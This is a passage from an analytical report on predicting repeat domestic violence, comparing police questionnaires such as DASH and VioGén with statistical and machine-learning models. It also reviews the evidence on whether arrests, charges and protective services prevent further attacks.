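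Forces use the grades very differently. *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2014 inspection that had data on the grades of 28 forces. Ten graded fewer than 10% of cases as high risk, and three graded more than 80% as high risk.

Turner, Medina and Brown (2019), in *Dashing Hopes*, compared officers' risk grades with what happened next in 41,570 cases of partner violence from an unnamed large city police force. Each case was the couple's first recorded incident in at least two years. Within a year, 5.6% of the victims had suffered serious harm, defined as a charge for a violent or sexual offence at least as serious as assault with injury. Officers had graded 3.7% of all cases as high risk, and those cases included 5.7% of the victims who suffered serious harm. Picking the same number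 of cases at random would have found 3.7% of those victims. The grade's AUC was 0.544.

In Greater Manchester it was lower still, at 0.515. Grogger and colleagues used 165,064 calls about current or former heterosexual partners from 2014 to 2018. The suspect was a woman in about one call in six. They counted violence with injury or a sexual offence between the same two people within a year, which followed 11.8% of calls. Slaps and punches that left no mark didn't count.

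Protection may have prevented some attacks on women officers graded high risk, but it can't explain much of the failure. In the cases that Turner and colleagues studied, 94% of the victims who suffered serious harm had a standard or medium grade.

One reason for the poor results is that officers rely on answers that don't predict serious harm well. Turner and colleagues found that officers' grades depended most on how frightened the victim was and whether she said the abuse was getting worse, but neither answer helped much in predicting serious harm. In Manchester, "very frightened" went with a slightly lower risk when the other answers were the same. So did conflict over contact with children, perhaps because other agencies step in when children are involved. Few people could learn from experience how much weight to give each answer, since no officer in the Manchester data had handled more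 than 282 of these calls and officers don't necessarily find out what happened afterwards.

The answers are also unreliable. When the form listed no criminal history for the abuser, police records showed one 52.1% of the time. The true error rate must be higher, because those records covered only one metropolitan area. The quality of the answers also depends on which officer asks the questions.

### The same answers with better weights, and then better records

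Turner and colleagues tried eight algorithms on the 27 answers. They preferred logistic regression, which adds up weighted answers as VioGén does but fits all the weights at once and converts the total into a probability. Its AUC was 0.596. They estimated that, of some 1,800 victims a year who suffered serious harm, it would have correctly flagged about 40 more than the officers did.

Grogger and colleagues compared the questionnaire with information the police already had about each person's crimes and domestic abuse calls over the previous two years. They trained their models on 90% of the couples and tested them on the other 10%, so no couple's calls appeared in both sets. The test set had 16,203 calls, of which 1,917 were followed by recorded violence within a year. The next table compares the methods when each flags roughly as many calls as the officers did.

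| Method | Calls flagged | Followed by violence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's DASH grade | 1,380 | 215 | 16% |
| Logistic regression on DASH answers and grade | 1,238 | 297 | 24% |
| Logistic regression on histories | 1,331 | 450 | 34% |
| Logistic regression on everything | 1,339 | 483 | 36% |
| Random forest on everything | 1,341 | 450 | 34% |

A model fitted to the questionnaire answers identified 82 more cases than the officer's judgement did. A model fitted to the histories instead identified another 153, and one that used both identified 33 more. Replacing logistic regression with a random forest reduced the number of cases identified by 33.

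Much of the predictive information in the histories is simply the number of previous calls. Violence followed 6.7% of first calls but 28.8% of calls from couples who had already called at least seven times. Ranking calls only by the couple's number of previous calls gives an AUC of about 0.66, calculated from the published totals. The model with all the DASH answers reached 0.636, and the one with 20 facts about the two people's histories reached 0.680.

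Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza (2022), in *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment*, gave their models still more data: ten years of charges, the time since the last incident, the ages of both people and neighbourhood statistics. They used one randomly chosen incident from each of about 60,000 couples. The AUC rose to 0.748, and leaving out DASH altogether changed it by 0.0001. The strongest predictor was how recently the abuser had been involved in another domestic abuse incident.

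They report that, with the same number of cases flagged, the model found 5.2 times as many of the victims at high risk of serious harm as the officers did. But their error rates imply that the model flagged about 4.2% of cases and the officers only about 2%, although officers had graded 4.2% as high. The spread of the results suggests that the officers' grades flagged nobody in about half of the test rounds. With equal numbers flagged, the model would have found about two and a half times as many of these victims as the officers did, which is still a large improvement.

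The team also compared ethnic groups. Officers gave a high grade to 5.6% of Asian victims and 4.3% of white victims, but recorded serious harm was less common among the Asian victims (3.5% against 4.4%). Officers may have overestimated the danger to Asian women, or these women may have been less willing to report a second attack. The team couldn't tell which from the data, particularly because officers left the victim's ethnicity blank in a third of cases. The model's errors also differed between groups, but the team found it more accurate than the officers for all of them.

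Police histories are less useful than these figures suggest. Only reported violence counts as an outcome, so a model that ranks frequent callers highest is partly predicting who will call again. Police also have the least history on women they are meeting for the first time. In Manchester, first calls made up 44% of all calls and a quarter of the calls that were followed by violence.

### Setting the cost of a missed attack

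The methods above flagged as many cases as the officers did, but a police force may want to flag more. Richard Berk, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, has long argued that the people who will use a forecast should first decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The researcher then builds that ratio into the model.

An invented group of 1,000 women shows how this works.

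| Earlier calls | Women | Attacked again | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| One | 300 | 24 | 8% |
| Two to four | 150 | 24 | 16% |
| Five or more | 50 | 16 | 32% |

Suppose police decide that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a woman's chance of another attack is p, the average harm is 10 × p if she is left unflagged and 1 × (1 − p) if she is flagged. Flagging her does less harm on average when p is above 1/11, or 9.1%. If a missed attack is R times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + R).

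| Cost ratio | Threshold | Women flagged | Attacks caught | False alarms | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| 10 to 1 | 9.1% | 200 | 40 | 160 | 44 |
| 20 to 1 | 4.8% | 500 | 64 | 436 | 20 |
| 30 to 1 | 3.2% | 1,000 | 84 | 916 | 0 |

Most algorithms use a ratio of 1 to 1 unless the researcher changes the settings. At this ratio, the ordinary logistic regression on DASH answers in Manchester flagged none of the 16,203 test calls, the same result as in the first row of the table.

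A random forest normally classifies a case by a majority vote of its trees. The researcher can change the mix of cases from which each tree learns instead of moving a threshold. In the example, she could keep every woman who was attacked again and one in ten of the others. Among women with two to four earlier calls, that leaves 24 who were attacked again and about 13 who weren't, so the forest would flag this group. It wouldn't flag women with one earlier call, because 24 who were attacked again and about 28 who weren't would remain. The result is the same as with the 9.1% threshold.

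"Ten to one" has two meanings in these studies. It can mean that police would accept ten false alarms to catch one more attack, as in the 10 to 1 row of the example. That row has 160 false alarms and 44 missed attacks, a ratio of only 3.6 to 1. Grogger and colleagues instead adjusted their samples until the model produced about ten false alarms for every attack it missed. If a police chief means the first and an analyst builds in the second, the model may flag far more women than the chief intended.

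The choice of ratio can also make a model look better than it is. Grogger and colleagues project that a random forest using only DASH answers, at 10 to 1, would miss 2,465 fewer cases a year than the officers' grades. But the model flagged half of all calls, while the officers flagged 8.5%. Flagging half of the calls at random would have achieved about 70% of that reduction. The ratio also barely affects how well a model ranks cases. For logistic regression on histories, the AUC was 0.68 or 0.69 at every ratio they tried. VioGén's designers could apply a cost ratio just as well by moving its thresholds.

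With missed violence deliberately weighted 10 to 1 against false alarms, the Manchester logistic regression on histories flagged 1,288 of the calls that were followed by violence and missed 629. It also raised 5,749 false alarms, which made up 82% of all its alarms. Berk and Sorenson (2019) warn in *An Algorithmic Approach to Forecasting Rare Violent Events* that for much rarer events, standard statistical methods can fail badly and researchers often can't produce forecasts accurate enough to be useful.

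### Release after arrest in a US city

A false alarm does much more harm when the response is jail. In the United States, a magistrate decides soon after an arrest whether to release the suspect until the next hearing. In *Forecasting Domestic Violence* (2016), Berk, Sorenson and Barnes trained a random forest to help with that decision, using criminal records, age and other information that courts already hold electronically. The data covered 28,646 domestic violence cases from January 2007 to October 2011, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn professors use machine-based process to predict domestic violence reoffenses* (2016). The cases included violence between relatives as well as partners.

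The model forecast one of three outcomes for each suspect within two years: an arrest for domestic violence with an injury, an arrest for domestic violence without one, or no such arrest. The team treated a wrong "no arrest" forecast as the worse error, so the model made that forecast only when the evidence for it was strong. About 90% of its "no arrest" forecasts were right. Under existing practice, police re-arrested about 20% of the people whom magistrates released. The team calculated that releasing only people with a "no arrest" forecast could cut that rate to 10% and might avert well over 1,000 arrests a year.

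That projection depends on how many more people magistrates would have to jail. The data contain about 5,900 releases a year, and about 1,200 of those people (20%) were re-arrested. To avert more than 1,000 of these arrests with a 10% re-arrest rate among those still released, magistrates would have had to keep more than two-thirds of the 5,900 in custody, unless police arrested many of the same people repeatedly. Magistrates would have had to hold these people for up to two years, although most of them would never have been re-arrested.

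In a summary of the study, *Machine Learning Risk Assessment at Preliminary Arraignments for Domestic Violence* (2016), the team calls detention expensive and potentially destructive, leaves open what courts should do with high-risk suspects, and mentions programmes that would address a suspect's behaviour outside jail. A publicity article from Penn Arts and Sciences, *Machine Learning Can Help Prevent Repeat Domestic Violence Offenses* (2016), announced that the method had "prevented more than 1,000 domestic violence arrests in one year", although no court had used it, as PhillyVoice reported.

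The main result compares the random forest with magistrates' existing decisions, so it doesn't show whether a random forest was necessary. A points score using the same criminal records might have done as well.

### Killings in London

Verrey, Ariel and colleagues (2023), in *Using machine learning to forecast domestic homicide via police data*, studied the 2,500 most serious domestic abuse cases that London's Metropolitan Police recorded from 2009 to 2019. Of these, 237 were killings, and the other 2,263 included attempted murders and intentional serious injuries. The team trained ten algorithms on 13 facts about the offence, the offender and the victim, then trained another model to combine their predictions, a method called a super learner. The combined model identified 78% of the killings, and 19% of the cases it flagged were killings. The team reports an AUC of 0.71 for this model, compared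 with 0.54 for the police's own risk grading.

However, the model learned to tell a record of a killing from a record of another very serious attack, not to forecast killings. The homicide records described the killings themselves, and the team had no earlier reports about the same couples. Verrey and colleagues acknowledge this and say that police couldn't use the model without retraining it on cases that later became homicides.

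The super learner's reported lead over the police grading is also doubtful. For every learned model in the study, the published AUC equals the average of the share of killings flagged and the share of other cases not flagged at a single cut-off. For the super learner, these shares are 0.78 and 0.64, which average 0.71. The published shares for the police grading are 0.44 and 0.80, which average 0.62. Measured the same way, the super learner's lead is 0.09, about half the reported figure.

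As with VioGén's H scale, the 19% depends on a sample in which almost one case in ten was a killing. London's police respond to about 7,600 domestic abuse offences a month and an estimated 25 domestic homicides a year. If the model were equally accurate on all of those offences, it would flag more than 32,000 a year, of which about one in 1,700 would be a killing.

### Simple and complex algorithms

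Several of these studies tested both logistic regression and more complex methods on the same records, which separates the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the data. The Manchester figures in the next table come from the models with a 10 to 1 ratio. The last column gives the best result for a single method built from decision trees.

| Records | Logistic regression (AUC) | Best tree-based method (AUC) |
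|---|---|---|
| DASH answers, Manchester | 0.636 | 0.611 |
| Histories, Manchester | 0.684 | 0.665 |
| Both, Manchester | 0.706 | 0.696 |
| Police and census records, unnamed force | 0.748 | 0.743 |
| Gravest cases, London | 0.599 | 0.686 |

Logistic regression did at least as well as more complex models everywhere except in London. The London result is only weak evidence that complex models predict better, because the AUC was calculated at a single cut-off, and a badly suited cut-off lowers that figure however well the model ranks cases. Turner and colleagues (2019) suggest that complex models usually do no better because the data contain little information and a lot of noise, which a flexible model can fit more easily.

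So most of the gain comes from the records. Fitted weights are better than an officer's impression of 27 answers, but logistic regression is enough to fit them. A force could get nearly all of the benefit from a score that officers can check by hand, provided its computers can look up both people's histories.

### What police use

Police in the Australian state of Victoria use a score of roughly this kind. *The Development of the VP-SAFvR* (McEwan, Ogloff and Shea, 2019) describes a rule-based tool built from criminal histories and 24,446 reports of family violence from 2013 and 2014. Victoria Police introduced it across the state in July 2019, according to Forensicare, the state's forensic mental health service. It is the first step in a system that passes the riskier cases to specialist investigators. *Improving police risk assessment of domestic violence* (2023) gives AUCs between 0.60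 and 0.75 for most of the Australian police tools tested. The learned models from Manchester and the unnamed British force fall within that range, near the top.

In England and Wales, the 2014 inspection led the College of Policing, the professional body for police, to review DASH. The College designed a shorter questionnaire with clearer wording, the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment (DARA), which was still being piloted when Turner and colleagues wrote in 2022. Some forces have since adopted DARA, but Research in Practice's *Policing child protection and domestic violence and abuse* describes DASH as still the most common tool. Better questions may produce more truthful answers, but they don't give the officer the couple's history, which was a better predictor than the whole questionnaire in both British studies that tested it.

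Grogger and colleagues proposed using the history before an officer sets out. A call handler would identify the two people, and a model would score their records within moments. Calls with a low score would get a low priority, and the handler would question the other callers further to weed out false alarms. This second step proved difficult when the team tried using the DASH answers to separate real from false alarms among the flagged calls. The second model flagged hardly anyone, whatever cost ratio they chose. The team's tests also don't cover the danger that a woman calling for the first time would often get a low score because police know nothing about her.

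These studies describe only one routine use of machine learning, by the probation and parole department in the city where Berk and colleagues studied arraignments. By 2016, the department had used machine-learning forecasts for more than five years. Those forecasts concern offenders in general, so they provide little information about partner violence.

The British models also left out officers' written accounts, which may record threats or controlling behaviour that no tick-box covers. *Harnessing Machine Learning in Tackling Domestic Violence*, a review of 22 studies, found five that used notes written by professionals and twelve that used social media posts, which are of little help to an officer assessing a particular couple.

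Newer work also looks beyond police files. In March 2026, *Beyond physical violence* introduced Lizzy, a tool for predicting repeat violence against women in Germany who have suffered physical violence from a partner. Its developers used both conventional scoring and machine learning, so they can publish a comparison of the two, which the American arraignment study lacked.

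## What is known about whether protection prevents violence

Every tool described so far estimates how likely a man is to attack again. Police use the estimate to decide whom to protect, assuming that protection prevents attacks and does the most good where the risk is highest. Case records alone can't confirm either assumption. If police patrol a woman's street and her husband stays away, her file looks the same whether the patrols deterred him or he never meant to come back.

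### How successful protection misleads a model

Suppose 1,000 women each face a 40% risk of another attack within a year, and that protection cuts it to 10%. Another 1,000 women face a 15% risk and get no protection.

| | Protected group | Unprotected group |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without protection | 40% | 15% |
| Recorded attacks | 100 | 150 |
| Risk a model learns from the records | 10% | 15% |

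A model that learns from these records wrongly ranks the second group as being at higher risk than the first. If police followed that ranking and moved all the protection to the second group, men would attack 400 of the 1,000 women in the first group. Even if protection also cut the second group's risk by three-quarters, total attacks would rise from 250 to about 440.

Including protection as a variable in the model only partly corrects for its effect on the recorded outcomes. If police protected every woman of a certain kind, there are no records of what happens to such women without protection, so the model's predictions for that case have to be extrapolated from other women. Both Spanish classifiers were trained on outcomes that protection had already altered. The distortion in Spain isn't strong enough to reverse the whole ranking, since women with higher VioGén scores still reported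 more new violence in the validation studies.

Effective protection can also make an accurate tool look inaccurate. If police protected no one, a tool that ranked the first group above the second would have an AUC of 0.66. If police protected the first group, the number of attacks would fall from 550 to 250, but the AUC would fall to 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that the same thing happens in medicine, for a simplified case with two groups of patients. If doctors used to treat nobody and now treat the high-risk group, the model's AUC falls when the treatment helps and rises when it does harm. VioGén's AUC of 0.62 to 0.64 may therefore understate how well its questions identify dangerous men, though the AUC does not show by how much. The paper also shows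 that if a model's predicted percentages are correct both before and after doctors start using it, the model has changed nothing and is useless for choosing treatment.

### New violence at each VioGén level

Raw rates of new violence are hard to interpret, as the follow-up forms that Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues analysed show. The table gives the share of forms after which police had recorded new violence by the next form. It separates forms where violence had already been reported since the previous assessment from those where it hadn't.

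| Applied level | No recent violence | Recent violence | Longest time to next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unappreciated | 9.5% | 27.8% | 60 days with a protection order, otherwise no deadline |
| Low | 4.6% | 15.1% | 60 days |
| Medium | 6.5% | 15.8% | 30 days |
| High | 6.2% | 11.5% | 7 days |
| Extreme | 6.0% | 14.9% | 72 hours |

The women with the least protection suffered new violence most often, but this does not show that protection works, because the rates cover very different lengths of time. If every review took place on the last permitted day, 4.6% at the low level would mean about 0.08% a day, and 6.0% at the extreme level would mean 2% a day, about 26 times as much. This calculation is rough, since women also report violence between reviews.

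Another reason the rate for "unappreciated" is probably too high is that women at this level without a protection order had no scheduled review, so police often had no reason to fill in another form unless something had happened. The published rates imply that the rate for "extreme" is based on only about 270 forms that reported no recent violence, about 16 of which were followed by new violence.

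Researchers could make the periods equal by counting new violence over, for example, the 30 days after every form. They would still be comparing women whom police had put at different levels because some seemed to be in more danger than others. A high daily rate of new violence at the extreme level could mean that a guard does little to prevent it, or that the rate would have been far higher without one.

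### Arrests and criminal charges

Measuring the effect of protection requires comparing women who faced the same danger but received different responses. *Deterrence or Backlash?* (Amaral, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison using more than 124,000 emergency calls about domestic violence in the English West Midlands. Dispatchers send a patrol that is free and nearby, so among calls from the same area, at similar times and with the same priority, chance largely determines whether a strict or a lenient team arrives.

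Comparing strict and lenient police teams can show the effect of an arrest. In an invented example, strict teams arrest the man in 5% of calls and lenient teams in 1%. Another call follows within a year in 47% of the strict teams' cases and 49% of the lenient teams'. If the teams differ only in how often they arrest, the four extra arrests per 100 calls prevented another call in two cases. Those arrests therefore lowered the chance of another call by 50 percentage points on average.

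By one estimate, an arrest cut the chance of another emergency call from the same address within a year by 51%. This figure applies only to cases in which one police team would have arrested the man and another wouldn't. These cases were unusually dangerous. The published estimates imply that, without an arrest, about 96% of them would have led to another call, compared with 49% of calls overall.

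An ordinary regression on the same data found no effect. Officers tend to arrest the more dangerous men, and the records don't contain everything officers see at the scene. The benefit of arrest and the greater danger of the arrested men therefore cancelled out in the estimate.

Without an arrest, 23% of these cases led to another call within 48 hours, and an arrest prevented nearly all of those calls. The reduction continued after the first four days, the longest police could hold a man without charging him. Giving advice, recommending an investigation or spending longer at the scene had little measurable effect.

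Fewer calls could also mean that arrests had made women afraid to call. If so, the remaining calls should involve worse attacks and come more often from neighbours. Amaral and colleagues found that severe repeat calls fell by 67%, while less serious ones didn't fall. Calls from victims fell by 36% and calls from other people by 57%, though the difference between these two declines could be due to chance.

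Charging the man also seems to help. *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Black, Grogger and colleagues, 2023) covers 154,102 incidents in Greater Manchester and counts violence with injury or a sexual offence within a year. It compares charged incidents with uncharged ones, and incidents that officers graded high risk with all the others.

| | Violence with it | Violence without it | Raw difference | Difference after weighting |
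|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge | 11.3% | 13.2% | 2.0 points lower | 4.9 to 5.9 points lower |
| High-risk grade | 16.5% | 12.6% | 3.8 points higher | 0.3 to 0.6 points lower |

The weighting makes the uncharged incidents resemble the charged ones. The team estimated each incident's chance of a charge from facts such as injuries, earlier calls and the victim's answers. An uncharged incident with a 75% chance of a charge counts as three incidents (0.75 / 0.25), and one with a 10% chance counts as a ninth of an incident. The charged men had been more dangerous to begin with, so the weighting more than doubled the estimated benefit of charging them.

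Randomised experiments on arrest have given less consistent results. In Minneapolis in 1981, researchers randomly assigned cases to arrest, sending the man away or counselling the couple. According to police records, 13% of the men in the arrest group reoffended, compared with 26% in the baseline group. Based on interviews with victims, the figures were 19% and 37%. In later experiments in Omaha, Charlotte and Milwaukee, however, the men assigned to arrest reoffended more than the others. Amaral and colleagues point out that the samples were small and that officers often ignored the assignment. Black and colleagues cite a re-analysis of the later experiments, which found that arrest reduced reoffending by an average of only 4%.

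### Services for women at high risk

The second row of the Manchester table matters more for a system like VioGén because it concerns protection that follows from a risk rating. Nearly all the high-risk victims whom British police refer to the panel of agencies get safety advice, and about 40% get help with housing. Black and colleagues detected no effect on violence, though their margin of error does not rule out a reduction of about two percentage points. An earlier study they cite matched 539 high-risk victims with 539 at lower risk and also found no effect.

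This is weaker evidence against the services than it seems. Weighting corrects only for differences that appear in the records, and unrecorded differences caused the ordinary regression in the West Midlands to miss a large effect of arrest. If officers give high grades partly because of unrecorded dangers, the services may have prevented attacks without the study detecting the effect. However, the same method did detect an effect of charges. The team also didn't know which services each woman received, so the result could reflect poor delivery rather than ineffective services.

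The American Lethality Assessment Program had more encouraging results when Messing, Campbell and colleagues evaluated it in seven police jurisdictions for *The Oklahoma Lethality Assessment Study* (2015). Officers ask the woman eleven questions. If her answers suggest a high risk that she will be killed, they tell her so and offer to put her straight through to an advocate at a domestic violence service, who helps her plan for her safety.

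The researchers interviewed one group of high-risk women before the programme began and another after it had started, then interviewed both groups again about seven months later. The interviews could capture violence the police never learned of. On a scale combining how often and how severely a partner attacked, violence fell in both groups, but by an estimated 12.6 to 16.6 points more in the programme group. For example, beating a woman up twice, punching her twice and slapping her once could score 17 points.

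The margins of error run from almost no benefit to a benefit of about 30 points. The final comparison covered 202 women who had spoken to an advocate and 212 from the earlier period. The researchers had lost touch with 42% of the first group and 38% of the second. If women still living with violent men were harder to reach after the programme began, the programme would look more effective than it was. Black and colleagues consider the losses too high for firm conclusions.

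It is also unclear how much the phone call itself contributed. About 46% of the women in the programme said their partner had been somewhere he couldn't reach them, such as jail, compared with 31% of the others. Women in the programme were also more likely to have obtained a protection order (34% against 24%). Those who applied for an order reported a larger fall in violence than those who didn't, but they chose to apply and may have differed in other ways.

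### Workshops for first-time offenders

Police can also try to change the man's behaviour. CARA (Cautioning and Relationship Abuse) is a British programme of two five-hour workshops for first-time, low-level offenders, who attend as a condition of avoiding court. Karavias, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *Impact evaluation and economic benefit analysis of a domestic violence and abuse*, matched participants with similar offenders, mostly from before the programme was available. In the West Midlands, participants committed 81% fewer offences over six months and 65% fewer over a year. In Hampshire, the reductions were 39% and 41%.

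The West Midlands percentages come from small numbers. The 191 participants committed about five recorded offences in six months; at the matched group's rate, they would have committed about 28. The researchers also moved four men who had skipped the workshops into the comparison group, which would make the programme look more effective if such men reoffend more. The severity of new crimes didn't fall significantly in either area. The study apparently counted new offences of any kind, so it doesn't show directly how many attacks on partners the workshops prevented.

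None of these studies measures the effect of VioGén's own patrols, visits or electronic tags. The Spanish study of breached protection orders covered only women with an order, so it can't show how many attacks the orders prevented.

### Who is at risk and who would benefit

To use protection well, police need to know both how high a woman's risk is and how much protection would lower it. The next table shows three invented groups of 100 women.

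| | Attacked without patrols | Attacked with patrols | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man ignores the police | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| The man fears arrest | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| The man is unlikely to return | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose police can patrol for only one of two groups of 100 women. Police following a perfect risk score would choose the group at higher risk, even if patrols would prevent four attacks there and twelve in the other group. Ranking women by risk matches ranking them by how many attacks patrols would prevent if patrols cut every woman's risk by the same proportion, but a risk score can't establish whether they do.

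van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a medical version of this mistake. A hospital reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients it expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours, although fast-growing tumours respond better. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model looks accurate while the policy based on it shortens lives.

Criminal charges seem to prevent more violence in higher-risk cases. Black and colleagues used a causal forest, a variant of the random forest whose trees separate cases by the estimated effect of an intervention, to find the groups in which charges worked best. They then checked the groups on cases they had held back. Charges reduced new violence most when the victim had given at least seven "yes" answers on the risk questionnaire and the man had more than one recorded domestic abuse crime in the past two years.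 In this group, the rate of new violence fell by 13.0 percentage points in the original data and 18.5 in the held-back cases. When the victim had given fewer than seven "yes" answers and the man had at most one recorded crime, the reductions were 1.2 and 1.8 points.

A police force that wanted investigators to prevent as much violence as possible would therefore start with the serious cases. The evidence doesn't show which cases should get the panel's services first, because the groups that seemed to benefit in the original data didn't benefit in the held-back cases. The CARA results suggest that some low-risk cases also deserve attention, since a cheap workshop may work for men whom police would never put under surveillance.

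Police can rank cases by benefit without abandoning the women in the first row of the invented table. If patrols don't stop a man, police have a reason to try another measure, such as moving the woman to a secret address or asking a judge to detain him. They would need to estimate the benefit of each measure separately, and a single score from low to extreme can't provide those estimates.

### Ways to measure the effect of protection

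VioGén's thresholds already allow a comparison between women who are in almost the same danger but are assigned different risk levels. With the invented thresholds used for Marta, a woman who scores 6.9 is classified as low risk and one who scores 7.1 as medium risk. If 12% of the women just below the line suffer new violence within six months and 9% of those just above it do, the medium level probably prevents about three attacks per 100 women. The true effect would be slightly larger, because officers raise some of the women below the line to medium.

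The Interior Ministry could make this comparison with the scores it already holds, without changing any woman's protection. It would have to leave out cases of special relevance, which seem to reach the medium level whatever their ordinary score. It would also need to check for a cluster of scores just above the line between low and medium risk, which could indicate that officers had adjusted answers to get women more protection. Police review medium-risk cases two or three times as often as low-risk cases and therefore hear about more incidents, so researchers would have to interview both groups on the same schedule. The result would apply only to women with scores near the line.

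Researchers could also use differences between officers, as in the West Midlands. Officers raised VioGén's recommendation on 8.9% of the forms that Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues studied and lowered it on 4.4%. Under the current protocol officers may not lower it, but some presumably still raise it more readily than others. If police stations assign cases according to who is on duty, researchers could compare women who happened to get a cautious officer with those who didn't.

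Introducing new measures in stages would let researchers test their effect. The 2025 protocol took effect everywhere on the same day, so no province could serve as a comparison. For the protocol it is now preparing, the ministry could stagger the start by province over a year, in random order. Every woman would eventually come under the new rules, and until then researchers could compare provinces that had started with those that hadn't.

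The clearest evidence would come from assigning extra measures at random. Every woman would keep at least the protection that her risk level requires, and a lottery would decide who also got, for example, a monthly visit from a specialist. Amaral and colleagues cite a randomised study from 2024 in which better access to non-police support services improved several outcomes for victims.

Such a trial would need about 3,200 women in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in new violence from 10% to 8%. That is feasible, since more than 89,000 women are at low risk. Killings are too rare to serve as the outcome. The rough upper estimate of the risk for women with the special-relevance mark is one in 1,080. Even if a measure halved that risk, a trial would need more than 50,000 of these women in each group, and VioGén has about 14,000 in total.

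When police can't give an extra protective measure to everyone, assigning it by lottery is much easier to defend than leaving a control group with no protection. Such a control group would mean withholding protection from women in danger, and the study of the first-report classifier rejected one for this reason. Police already ration patrols using cut-offs that experts chose without knowing what the patrols achieve. If a lottery showed that the extra visits did nothing, officers could spend the time on something that might help.

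The objection becomes stronger if there are enough officers to offer the measure to everyone, or if early results show a clear benefit. An independent committee should be able to stop the lottery in either case. The lottery should exclude women at high or extreme risk, who should get every measure available. Only 959 women were at those levels in early December 2026, so excluding them would hardly shrink a trial.

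## Field studies and audits of how the scores are made and used

The studies described so far used the answers on the form without examining how officers obtained them. An officer had to ask a woman for each answer, often at night and while she was frightened, and then decide what to enter. Researchers have spent hundreds of hours watching British police do this. In Spain, the main outside evidence comes from an audit whose team never saw VioGén's data.

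### The officer effect

Myhill, Hohl and Johnson (2023), in *The ‘officer effect’ in risk assessment for domestic abuse*, analysed all 118,512 DASH forms that one English police force completed between March 2018 and April 2021. About 3,080 officers filled them in, averaging 38.5 forms each. For each of the 27 questions, the team split the variation in answers into differences between officers and differences among cases handled by the same officer. The share between officers, called the intraclass correlation, would be 0 if it made no difference which officer asked the question.

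In ordinary surveys, differences between interviewers usually account for 1.5% to 3.2% of the variation in answers. For DASH, differences between officers accounted for 7% of the variation on the least affected question, 32% on the most affected, and 17% in the total number of "yes" answers. The next table converts some of these shares into rates of "yes" answers, using the standard formula for this kind of model. About one officer in six would record "yes" less often than the lower rate, and about one in six more often than the higher rate.

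| Question | "Yes" on all forms | Share between officers | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury in this incident | 13.9% | 7% | 8% | 20% |
| Conflict over contact with children | 14.7% | 8% | 8% | 21% |
| Abuser is controlling or very jealous | 20.1% | 17% | 9% | 33% |
| Abuser has tried to strangle or drown the victim | 8.8% | 20% | 3% | 15% |
| Victim feels isolated from family and friends | 9.5% | 22% | 3% | 16% |
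| Abuser has threatened or attempted suicide | 14.8% | 28% | 4% | 27% |
| Abuser has hurt somebody else | 11.0% | 32% | 2% | 20% |

Some of these differences probably arise because police don't assign calls at random. An officer who works nights in a town centre meets different couples from one who covers villages by day. Myhill and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because they couldn't identify repeat victims, but differing caseloads inflate the estimates. The injury question gives a rough idea of how much. Officers have little room for interpretation when someone has a broken nose, so much of the 7% for that question may reflect caseloads. The larger shares on other questions are harder to explain that way.

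Many of the badly affected questions concern coercive control, a pattern of behaviour such as isolation, surveillance and threats through which one partner dominates the other. But some questions on other subjects are affected more than the question directly about control. Differences between officers account for 17% of the variation in answers to that question, compared with 22% for weapons and 27% for the abuser's criminal history, which police could look up.

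Field notes from six other forces help explain the differences. The researchers accompanied officers for about 580 hours between 2012 and 2020 and interviewed 67 officers and staff in depth. In one case, a woman said her partner always had to get his way "or there'd be trouble", and the officer recorded "no" for control. She then confirmed that her partner had gripped and squeezed her throat, and the officer recorded "no" for strangulation. Another officer asked, "he doesn't control you, does he?" Some officers felt foolish asking about sex or pets, so they skipped those questions and ticked "no". One said he sometimes completed the form without asking the questions, and made the case look low-risk to prove that it wasn't a domestic incident.

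Officers can see an injury from the incident they were called to, but they have to recognise control from the history the victim tells them. The wording of DASH makes control harder to recognise. One question asks whether the abuser "constantly" harasses the victim, and a woman whose former partner had waited outside a friend's house answered "no" because it wasn't constant. Answers to later questions also vary more between officers, perhaps because officers or victims lose patience. Myhill and colleagues also saw careful interviews, but chose to concentrate on the failures.

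An invented example shows how such failures affect a risk score. Suppose that partners have strangled 200 of 1,000 women, and that 20% of these women suffer another attack, compared with 10% of the other 800. If officers record only half of the strangulations, 900 women appear to have no such history, and 100 of them (11%) suffer another attack. The relative risk falls only from 2 to 1.8, so researchers validating the tool would hardly notice. But 100 of the strangled women get no points for strangulation, although their risk is twice that of women who were never strangled.

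Clearer questions help somewhat. DARA, the shorter British questionnaire, asks how often behaviours happen instead of whether they do. In pilots in three police forces, officers using it recorded controlling behaviour more often and graded cases more appropriately, but some who recognised the control still graded the case too low.

Nobody appears to have published the same calculation for Spain, though the ministry could probably run it, because VioGén's users log in under their own names. The result would matter most for the H scale, where a man's suicide threats carry the largest weight. In England, the answer to the question about suicide threats depended heavily on who asked it. Differences between officers may be smaller in Spain, where they have to check the woman's account against other sources.

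### Repairing police records

Machine-learning models that use police histories don't need the questionnaire, but they depend on other information recorded by the same officers. Cook, Weir and Humphreys (2025), in *Improving police recorded crime data for domestic violence and abuse*, obtained records of 19,013 incidents from 2020 to 2024 from a UK police force with a good record for accuracy. They could not use 26% of the records because of blank fields, duplicated notes or inconsistent entries. Some were flagged as domestic abuse although the suspect was only an acquaintance.

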